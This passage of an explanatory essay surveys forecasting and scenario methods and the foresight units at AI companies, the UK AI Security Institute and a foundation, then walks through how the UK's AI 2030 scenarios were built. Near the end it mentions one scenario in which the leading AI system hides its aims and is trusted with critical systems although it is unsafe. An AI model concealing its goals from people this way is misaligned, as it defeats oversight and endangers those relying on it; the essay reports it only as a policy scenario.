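# Forecasting and scenario work inside institutions: how organisations concerned with existential risk prepare long-term decisions about emerging technologies

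## What are forecasts and scenarios, and why do institutions produce them?

Forecasting and scenario work means studying what may happen in the future to help people who have to make decisions now. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and large companies began paying staff to do it in the decades after the Second World War. More recently, some AI companies, government bodies and foundations have hired staff for this work because they are concerned about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). A forecasting unit is a group of staff, inside an organisation or working directly for it, who produce forecasts or scenarios to inform its decisions. The decision maker they serve is a person with authority to commit the organisation's money or staff, or to set its rules.

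### The main terms, applied to cheap DNA synthesis

Companies make DNA to order and charge for each base, or letter, of the genetic sequence. The price has fallen a long way since the 1990s. Cheap DNA speeds up vaccine research but also makes it easier to build a dangerous virus. A health ministry might want to think ahead about both effects.

A forecast is a statement about a future event, usually with a probability, that people can later check. The ministry might forecast, "There is a 30 percent chance that by the end of 2030 at least one supplier will publicly list gene-length DNA at under one cent per base." In January 2031 anyone can check the price lists. The written rules for deciding whether the event happened, such as which suppliers count and how long a gene has to be, are called resolution criteria.

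A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. In this case, it might describe over several pages how a benchtop machine that small laboratories can afford comes on the market and orders to the big suppliers dry up, ending the checks those suppliers make on customers and sequences. Later in the scenario, an outbreak of unclear origin leads two governments to ban the machines outright.

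Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. It produces something like a list of those signs, which might include a new patent, a start-up's price sheet and a hobbyists' guide to second-hand machines, though none of these proves much alone.

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. It includes horizon scanning, forecasting and scenario work. The ministry would consider its scan, its forecasts and perhaps four scenarios together when deciding whether a law requiring safety checks inside the machines is worth passing this year. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats horizon scanning, trend analysis and scenarios as methods within a wider effort to anticipate technology.

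Older texts use some of these words differently. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used "forecasting" for mapping out possible futures and "predicting" for statements about a single one. "Scenario" has a reputation for being used even less consistently. To test this common complaint within the field, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected more than 400 full and partial definitions, and they found a good deal of agreement. A scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and about forces outside the organisation, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. They drew mostly on the school that grew up at the oil company Shell, so some of that agreement may come from the sample. Other schools write about preferred or probable futures, and some well-known recent scenarios about AI are not part of a set.

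### How to score a forecast

Because a forecast names an event and a probability, other people can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, since (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. Some authors add the squared differences for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.

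The score squares the error so that forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but writes down q. Their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The choice of q doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 but writes 1 to sound decisive has an expected score of 0.20, compared with 0.16 if they had written 0.8.

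Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.8, about 80% occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose 50 of 100 events will happen. A forecaster who gives every event 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but provides no information about which events are more likely. A second forecaster gives 0.9 to half the events and 0.1 to the other half, and the events happen at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a lower (better) Brier score of 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

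### Deep uncertainty, and why existential risks strain both tools

All of this depends on questions that eventually get answers. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a class of problems where such questions are lacking, which it calls deep uncertainty. Analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main driving forces relate to one another, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the results. They may not even agree on the list of possible outcomes. More data will not necessarily settle how to value the results. Two officials can have all the same facts about DNA synthesis and still disagree about how much delay to vaccine research is acceptable for the sake of safety.

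Existential risks are especially hard to forecast, partly because there is no past frequency to work from. A car insurer can estimate risk from millions of accidents, but humanity has never gone extinct, and that record is compatible with many different annual probabilities of extinction. Technologies that might create such a risk present the same problem. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most valuable work at or above human level, though sources differ on the exact definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI has no precedent, which limits the use of historical analogies, and that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration.

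Long-range models are also hard to test. A model that predicts next week's weather can be checked every week, but a model of the next hundred years can't be checked in time to be useful, so disputes about it tend to drag on. The best-known example that Lempert and colleagues discuss is World3, the computer model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. It had 149 equations and tables, and it tended to show growth straining the planet's resources until the economy collapsed. Economists objected that it left out prices, which push people to use less of whatever grows scarce. Others thought its assumptions about technology were too pessimistic. Nobody could settle the argument by comparing the model's output for 2070 with the world in 2070.

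The third difficulty, peculiar to extinction, is that nobody would be left to check the forecast if the event happened. This biases the score, because a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of zero will get a perfect Brier score in every world where someone can calculate it. Even for catastrophes that leave survivors, the score barely changes with differences in probability that matter greatly for policy. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, the expected penalty for the error is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. It would take a vast number of such questions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Units can ask about earlier events that they can check, such as the price of DNA, but they then need a separate argument linking the price to the catastrophe.

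The scoring problem doesn't apply to scenarios, because nobody scores them. Their weakness is selection, since a handful of stories covers a tiny share of what could happen and writers choose the ones that sound believable. Herman Kahn, who did much to establish the method, called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), but he warned against relying on it because history is likely to produce events that most observers would have found implausible. His defence of the method applies quite well to existential risk. Where real cases are scarce, scenarios can serve as artificial case histories, and they force the analyst to work through details that an abstract discussion would skip.

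### Where the methods came from

Kahn's subject was nuclear war, and both expert forecasting and scenario writing developed at RAND through work on it. In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-size bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several more questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. The highest answer was now about twice the lowest, down from 100 times, but nobody knew whether the right number was within that range.

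Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, publicly described the procedure under its current name, Delphi. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists its three features: the experts answer anonymously, the organisers feed back a summary between rounds, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's opinion. Anonymity was meant to stop experts from yielding to a persuasive talker or defending a view merely because they had voiced it in public.

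For example, in a 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer sent four questionnaires, about two months apart, to each of six panels with a total of 82 respondents. One panel estimated when hereditary defects would be controlled by using chemicals to alter genes. Each expert assigned probabilities to future periods, and the organisers used these to find the year by which that expert thought the chance reached 50 percent. The median year was 1993, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1982 and 2033. The organisers then reworded the question and asked people with outlying views for their reasons. By the last round, the median was 2000 and the middle half ran from 1990 to 2010. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the more precise wording explained some of the narrowing.

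That worry is fair for Delphi in general, because agreement among experts is easy to mistake for knowledge. Lempert and colleagues later counted that seven of the study's eight specific projections for 2000 had failed. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and had no scientific validation. The method remained in use, partly because its aim changed. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues used a variant called Policy Delphi to find disagreements among 29 European experts on AI governance.

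Kahn's scenarios instead started with a situation, such as a war, and a hypothetical chain of events that could plausibly lead to it. The word "scenario" came from the film business. In the version Spaniol and Rowland retell, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling. Kahn took the method with him when he left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, another research organisation.

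The scenario method reached business through Shell. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives an insider's account. Since 1965 the company had run a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Longer-range studies suggested that the oil market was about to turn in the sellers' favour, which would make the system's forecasts wrong. Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's approach there and at first got little from it. Combining two obvious uncertainties gave four futures but no help in choosing between them. The approach became useful when he separated what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose consequences had yet to arrive. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach the cities downstream within days.

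Wack's team applied the idea to oil by looking at what each exporting country wanted. No country had both very large reserves and a pressing use for more income, so the countries that could pump more had good reason not to. In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers a set of scenarios in which supply broke down around 1975. The real crisis came in the autumn of 1973. Yet Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really acted on the scenarios, and he came to think that the job was to change how managers saw the world, using the document as a means to do so. This has become the founding story of scenario planning, but it deserves some caution because Wack ran the team and wrote his account more than a decade later. The success may also owe as much to good analysis of the oil exporters as to the scenario format.

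Probability forecasting took its present form much later, in US intelligence. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American spy agencies, ran a tournament in which university teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. The organisers graded these forecasts using Brier scores. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and had roughly the best 2 percent work together. It called them superforecasters, a word that now means generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, so the tournament could not show how accurate the same people would be over decades.

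### The two purposes

Institutions give two reasons for funding this work. The simpler one is to estimate what will happen. Gordon and Helmer argued that governments plan schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead whether or not anyone can see that far, and that every such plan contains a guess. It is better to get that guess from experts systematically than to leave it unstated. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, wrote of replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles". This claim is modest and hard to dispute, since the forecast only has to improve on what the planner would have assumed otherwise.

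Wack objected that forecasts are right often enough to earn trust and then fail when it matters. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. The other purpose of this work is therefore to prepare for several things that might happen. Lempert and colleagues propose asking which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Sarma and colleagues compare the situation to defence planning, where staff prepare for a dangerous contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. But they still think trends in computing power and investment help predict where AI is going.

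An organisation probably can't prepare for several futures without some use of probabilities. A ministry with money for two contingency plans and a list of five dangers has to rank the dangers, and calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of its probability. Lempert and colleagues would reply that in a contested field each side picks the probabilities that favour its own policy, so it is wiser to look for actions that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures. This approach depends less on probabilities, but somebody still has to decide how wide the range should be. Shell's planners used both forecasts and scenarios. By 1973 they were sure that oil prices would rise steeply within the decade, and told their managers so without hedging. They did not know when the rise would begin, how high it would go or how governments and oil companies would react, so they wrote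 scenarios about those questions.

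## What do forecasting units do in organisations concerned with existential risk?

Shell's planners worked inside the company, close to its managers and to what it knew about the oil trade. Several organisations concerned with existential risk now have staff in roughly similar positions, including the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the foundation Coefficient Giving. Other groups work from outside, such as Sentinel, a small team that watches for coming catastrophes. Some of these people give probabilities, but many don't, and "forecaster" is rarely their job title.

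### The futurists at OpenAI

OpenAI employed people with a forecasting background before it had a forecasting unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already written a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026, worked on governance there from 2022 to 2024. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes detailed scenarios.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave Joshua Achiam the new post of Chief Futurist. Achiam had joined as a safety researcher and then led the mission alignment team, which the company set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved that team's seven employees elsewhere. Achiam appears to work with fewer people in his new post. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he names one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national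 laboratories and for the intelligence agencies.

Achiam described the job as "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". One theme was how AI might interact with world events and progress in other sciences. Another was test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on a question to get a better answer. Achiam thought this had surprising consequences for markets and rivalry between states, presumably because whoever can pay for more computing gets more out of the same model.

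The first product was a paper on international security, which Achiam wrote with Pruet and others at OpenAI. In the same newsletter, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarised its argument that wide disagreement among experts about where AI is going is itself a danger, because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate. Baker concluded that governments should not wait for firmer evidence, and that those that understand the range of possibilities early will do better than those that guess most precisely. Her advice resembles Lempert and colleagues' case for planning without agreed probabilities, and it also suits OpenAI's commercial interests.

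Achiam held the post for about five months. In July, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职* (2026) that he would leave that month, after almost nine years at the company. He gave no specific reason, but said that the world now knew about AI's potential and that he could probably pursue the mission outside a leading lab too. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed his exit among a run of departures from safety and alignment work, though the timing doesn't establish why he left.

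By then OpenAI had started a second unit, Strategic Futures, under Dean Ball. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) calls him the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan. In his announcement, Ball (2026) wrote that the team's mandate was to help the company's leadership shape policy on the most advanced AI. The team belongs to Global Affairs, the department that deals with governments. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* describes a deliberately small group that operates "like an internal think tank". The program manager would write briefings for executives, keep a log of decisions, and coordinate with the legal, research and safety staff.

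Most of what outsiders can see of the team is its blog. Ball (2026) explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the blog is about how a free society should change so that people keep their rights and agency once AI is transformative. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which has given ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines could do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres could supply the revenue, rulers might no longer need that cooperation. The team therefore treats concentrated power as the largest long-run risk.

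That argument depends on how capable the machines become, and Ball accepts that the work will need "a great deal of forecasting". His example is the structure of firms, which he expects AI to change much as the railways helped create the modern corporation. But the launch post gives no probabilities or dates, and its principles are mostly about what ought to happen. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture published in November, Ball (2026) likewise sets aside urgent problems such as software vulnerabilities to ask where things might be heading. Both pieces carry a notice that the views are Ball's own, which leaves him free to speculate but means that nobody can infer OpenAI's plans from the blog.

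### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched its institute in March 2026 under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. The institute combined three existing research teams, which stress-test AI models, study how people use them and track their effect on jobs and the economy. Anthropic said at the launch that the institute was also working on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI would interact with the legal system. In an advertisement for analysts, Anthropic called the institute an "externally-facing function" but asked for memos for the company's leaders as well as for the public. It has also advertised for an economist, whose work would include building scenario-based forecasting tools for economic paths that have no historical precedent.

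The fullest example so far of the Institute's work on the future is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Clark about whether AI systems could come to design their own successors. It begins with a public trend in the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that the best models can complete about half the time. That length had been doubling roughly every four months and had reached 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, it would double three more times in a year, to 96 hours, or twelve working days, so the report said that models might manage tasks of several weeks in 2027.

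They then added figures that only Anthropic had. In May 2026 its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the authors call "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the authors thought was also somewhat too high.

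The team also tested research judgement, using 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. These figures favour the models because the sample consists of human mistakes. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise over five months is therefore more informative than either figure alone, though it still depends on the Claude judge being reliable.

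The report uses this evidence to sketch three futures. In one, progress stalls but today's AI spreads through the economy. In another, AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. In the last, AI systems build their successors without people. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely and the third plausible, and says the evidence points towards the second. The report gives no probabilities, but in May Clark had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His estimate is nearly a forecast in the strict sense, but it still needs resolution criteria, because people could argue about whether a model had "fully" trained its successor if a manager had set the budget and approved the result.

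The main advantage of a unit like this is inside information. An outside group probably couldn't have produced the figures on code or research judgement. But outsiders can't check those figures either, and Anthropic chose which ones to release.

### A team in the British government

The AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its Strategic Awareness team is responsible for keeping the rest of government informed about the frontier of AI so that it can prepare for AGI. In an advertisement for a research lead, the institute said the team was doing "scenario-based foresight work and tracking of key developments". The lead would identify important scenarios for AI's abilities and effects, and might also follow developments as they happen. The team is separate from the Government Office for Science, which has written its own AI scenarios.

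The team separates research from persuasion more clearly than the company units do. Alongside the research lead, it advertised for an engagement lead responsible for "successfully engaging key government decision makers" (AI Security Institute, *Technical Engagement Lead- Strategic Awareness*). The research lead must qualify for developed vetting, a high level of security clearance largely limited to UK nationals. Pay ranged from £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic was offering its analysts $295,000 to $345,000, so the team must find qualified people who can pass the vetting and will accept much less money.

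Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute work close to the prime minister's office. The Institute's job listing *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* mentions "direct lines to No. 10", and the Institute notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*), so its researchers can compare finished models from many companies. But they have little direct information about models still in development. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that companies do not tell them how they make their top models, and that the Institute has no power to regulate the companies. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, can see their own company's next model but not its competitors'.

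Much of the output is confidential. The main public product is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of testing to show how quickly models were improving in cyber security, biology, chemistry and software engineering. Beaumont, who directs the Institute, describes exercises and briefings that helped national security staff and other officials plan for new AI abilities and coordinate in a crisis. He doesn't say which team ran them, but they match the Strategic Awareness job description well.

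### A foundation that scores its own predictions

At Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds work on AI safety and other causes, the staff who investigate possible grants also make the forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the foundation's first experiments with numerical predictions to early 2016. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that the foundation tried them because grant decisions depended on uncertain, subjective judgements, for example about what a grantee could do and what would happen with or without the grant. Writing down a probability records part of that judgement so that staff can check it later.

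*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives an example of a typical prediction by Open Philanthropy staff, that a grantee has a 70 percent chance of reaching its first milestone within a year. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Open Philanthropy reported that 1,345 of these were ready for scoring and that staff had scored 743.

The average Brier score on those was 0.217, about 13 percent better than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. A standard piece of algebra shows where the improvement came from, by splitting the score into three parts:

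Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the rates at which the events happened, so 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points, which is good. Uncertainty depends only on how many of the events happened, and 0.250 means that about half of them did. Resolution measures how well the forecasters separated likely events from unlikely ones, and it lowers the score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a resolution of 0.037 by sorting the events into two equal piles, one in which 69 percent came true and one in which 31 percent did. That degree of separation is useful but fairly modest. Open Philanthropy drew a similar conclusion, but doubted that better resolution would be worth the effort.

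The figures probably make the staff's forecasting look a little better than it was, though the size of the effect is unknown. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, often because only they were in touch with the grantee. The 743 scored predictions were also not a random sample, and many overdue predictions were left unscored until the grant came up for renewal. Pooling all the answers, Prieto found weak evidence that staff were overconfident. One reader suggested that this might be deliberate, since an investigator who wants a grant approved has a reason to write 90 percent.

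The exercise also provides little evidence about how well staff predict the distant future. About half the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13 percent covered four years or more. Accuracy showed no clear relation to the time span, but staff chose their own questions and may have picked long-range ones that seemed safe. Scoring also can't fully test the judgement behind a grant, because the foundation can see whether the grantee met the milestone but not what would have happened without the money.

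### Forecasters outside the decision-making organisations

Sentinel's forecasters watch for signs of catastrophe rather than advising a single organisation. *Foresight team*, an early Sentinel document, describes anonymous members drawn from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They met weekly under a rotating leader to compare what they had noticed, and circulated the minutes. Software searched the news for keywords, passed the results to a language model and emailed the forecasters about anything that looked urgent. Sentinel called this system "ad-hoc and underbaked". If a catastrophe seemed to be coming, the team would alert an emergency response group and then the public, and help work out what might happen next and how likely each possibility was.

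The events Sentinel gave as examples included the invasion of Ukraine, North Korean tests, and a joke by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had achieved AGI internally. It would be hard to write a rule in advance that caught such varied events, which is a reason to have people read the news and argue about it each week.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered an early-warning project for AI crises but was put off because its researcher Marie Davidsen Buhl worried that nobody could specify the signs well enough to monitor them. Her main proposal was for a group that would write scenarios for all the organisations working to reduce existential risk from AI. The group would pick an important change that might come within about five years, such as strong evidence that human-level AI was a year away, or a war between the United States and China. It would work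 out how the organisations ought to respond, ask them how they actually would, and compare the two. It would then base recommendations on the gaps that appeared in several scenarios. The group would also run simulation exercises to test how leaders work under pressure and get them used to dealing with each other.

The argument for sharing this work is that everyone benefits from a good analysis, but no single organisation benefits enough to pay for it, so too little will be done. Rethink Priorities suggested starting with one scenario, which would take two people about a month and cost around $16,000 in salaries. After about 20 hours of research, Buhl was only moderately enthusiastic, because the people best able to do the work might be more useful in direct policy jobs, there might be few new insights left to find, and the leaders whose support mattered most would be hard to bring together.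 The last worry seems the most serious, because the pilot would cost so little. A scenario group inside a company has less of this problem because it can call a meeting with its own executives.

### Five tasks

Forecasting units have five tasks: tracking, estimating, writing scenarios, warning and advising. Tracking means measuring what is happening now, as the AI Security Institute does when it tests models. Estimating covers forecasting and extrapolating trends. Warning means telling people about a danger in time for them to act, and advising means recommending what they should do.

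In the table, "shown" means the organisation has published an example of the work or results from it. "Stated" means the organisation says its staff do or will do the task but has not published an example. A dash means the task is not a clear part of the unit's role.

| Unit | Tracking | Estimating | Writing scenarios | Warning | Advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Futurist, OpenAI (February to July 2026) | — | — | — | stated | shown |
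| Strategic Futures, OpenAI | — | stated | stated | — | stated |
| Anthropic Institute | shown | shown | shown | stated | shown |
| AI Security Institute, including Strategic Awareness | shown | — | stated | stated | stated |
| Coefficient Giving's grant staff | — | shown | — | — | stated |
| Sentinel's foresight team | shown | stated | stated | shown | — |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Strategic Futures is marked "stated" for scenarios because it says it develops views of desirable long-range outcomes, which not everyone would call scenarios. The Anthropic Institute is marked "shown" for estimating largely because of Clark's personal forecast and the extrapolated trend in task length.

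The tasks require different skills and access. Inside information is most useful for tracking. Estimating requires questions that will eventually be answered, and grants supply these through their milestones and renewal dates, which may explain why the foundation has such a full record. Warning depends on speed and on knowing whom to contact. Someone who is good at one task may be ordinary at another, and a unit's thoughtful essays about the next thirty years do not show that it would notice a crisis next month.

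### Evidence that the work changes decisions

Anthropic makes the strongest claim, writing in the Institute's research agenda that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" (Anthropic, 2026). For example, the company might publish data that it would otherwise have kept private, as it does with its index of how people use AI at work. It might also change how it releases a technology, as it did when analyses of cyber threats informed Project Glasswing, which used an Anthropic model to find flaws in important software. If that account is right, research affected a major decision in the case of Glasswing. But the account is the company's own, and the agenda describes threat analysis rather than long-range forecasting.

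In the agenda, Anthropic also says it expects the Institute's work to become an important input for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board. It also asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities, to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. As of 2025, Anthropic's safety policy included informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. The company said it aimed to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, which implies that it could not yet do so.

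Investigators at Coefficient Giving include forecasts in the documents that recommend grants, so the forecasts are part of the decision process. Open Philanthropy says it has found forecasting useful for its own decisions. When asked how the predictions affected grants, Prieto deferred to the decision makers but thought they treated the predictions as one piece of evidence among others. The scores can't show how much the predictions affect grants, because staff can only score a prediction about a grant's results if the foundation makes the grant. Any grant that was stopped by a low probability would be missing from the data.

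There is good evidence that the AI Security Institute has access to policy makers, and some evidence that it delivers its findings to them. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists "state awareness" among its main routes to impact, meaning that it shares findings with policy makers to help them choose better-targeted measures. The exercises and briefings took place, and Beaumont says that they ensure the country is not caught off guard, but he gives no example of a plan or rule that officials changed afterwards. Such changes may exist, since The Star reports that the Institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and nobody would publish a successful warning to the security services.

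OpenAI's units have so far described their influence only as an aim. Ball's mandate is to help the leadership, and the job advertisement describes the meetings and documents through which that would happen, but neither identifies a decision that the team has affected. The team is less than six months old, so it is early to expect one. Even a rough estimate of influence, like the one Wack gave for Shell, would require someone at OpenAI to record what executives intended to do before they read the team's work and what they did afterwards.

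## How is a set of contrasting scenarios built?

The British government's AI scenarios come from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works under the government's chief scientific adviser. Its staff wrote a first set quickly in 2023 to inform an international summit on AI safety that November. The AI Security Institute, which also tests models, helped with the latest version. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how the staff got from a long list of unknowns to five stories about the year 2030, which makes it a good example to follow.

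### From 27 unknowns to five axes

The team used reading and workshops to identify 27 unknowns that could shape AI by 2030, such as how much computing power developers can get and how much conflict there is in the world. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties (factors that are both very important and very uncertain): what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed in workshops or as reviewers.

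GO-Science assumed in every scenario that AI models would keep improving and that a few companies would stay at or near the front, because it considered both developments too likely to treat as uncertain.

The team then gave each critical uncertainty an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes. The access axis, for example, ran from big technology companies controlling models that need a great deal of computing power to start-ups and open source developers running cheaper models on their own machines. GO-Science admitted that allowing only two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of combinations and planned to put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

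Grouping the 27 unknowns into five axes probably did more to limit the possible futures than any later step. With two outcomes for each unknown, there would be 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million. Five axes give 2⁵, or 32. But each axis combines several unknowns, which then can't vary separately. The access axis, for example, pairs open models with lower computing needs, so it excludes a future in which companies give away enormous models that hardly anyone can afford to run.

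### Checking the outcomes in pairs

Many of the 32 combinations make little sense. GO-Science removed them using morphological analysis, a method of listing every combination of several factors' values and striking out those that contradict themselves. The analyst checks outcomes two at a time for contradictions. Five factors make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and each pair has 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of outcomes, so the analyst makes 40 judgements.

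Take the pair of safety and use. The experts thought that safe systems fitted best with wide use and unsafe systems with limited use, since people and businesses are unlikely to trust AI that worries them. An analyst might fill in the four cells like this:

| | Higher use | Lower use |
|---|---|---|
| **More safe** | fits well | possible |
| **Less safe** | inconsistent | fits well |

Rejecting one cell removes every combination that contains it. The other three factors can still take either value, so "less safe, higher use" occurs in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations, and 24 remain. Suppose the analyst also rejects open access together with high global cooperation, because the experts thought governments would struggle to cooperate over technology that nobody controls. That cell also occurs in eight combinations, but two of them were already removed, so 18 remain.

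GO-Science's check left 13 futures. Four rejections out of the 40 judgements can be enough to reduce the set to that number if they overlap in a particular way, so one mistaken judgement can remove many futures.

Rejecting "less safe, higher use" could easily be such a mistake. GO-Science's own description of the unsafe extreme includes AI running some critical systems because people put usefulness before safety. None of the five 2023 scenarios combined low safety with high use, but one in the updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), does. In it, countries race each other and the leading AI system hides its aims, so people let it run critical systems even though it is unsafe.

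Other pairs, such as low AI adoption and mass job losses from AI, come closer to a real contradiction. GO-Science notes in the update that AI can only displace large numbers of workers if many firms adopt it. A careful analyst would reject pairs like this one and think harder about those that merely seem unlikely.

### Why the number of combinations explodes

The number of combinations is the product of the number of outcomes for each factor. A sixth factor with two outcomes doubles the total from 32 to 64. Adding a middle outcome to each of the original five factors instead raises the total from 32 to 3⁵, or 243. The number of pair judgements grows much more slowly. For n factors with k outcomes each, it is n(n − 1)/2 × k².

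| Factors | Outcomes for each | Combinations | Pair judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 90 |
| 9 | 2 | 512 | 144 |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 375 |

With five two-way axes, checking outcomes in pairs takes slightly more judgements than reading through all 32 combinations, and it saves work only with larger sets. It may still be worth doing with five axes, because two outcomes are easier to think about than five, and a critic can point to the exact judgement they disagree with.

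### The vote and the stories

The experts then voted on the 13 remaining combinations to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science called these Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and AI Disappoints. The team wrote a full story for each scenario, including the events that led up to it, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis.

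The vote therefore discarded eight futures that had passed the consistency check. The aim was to stretch officials' thinking, so it makes sense to have chosen for diversity and interest. But a likely future that was dull would tend to be voted out. Because the five stories weren't chosen at random, the number that go badly doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

The selection also left out futures in which countries work together well. The five scenarios scored 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on global cooperation, so an official could not use them to see how a policy would fare in such a future. This was partly deliberate, because GO-Science had decided to leave out British government action. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so GO-Science left out largely favourable futures as well. It did include a separate sketch of what a good future might look like.

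### The June 2026 update

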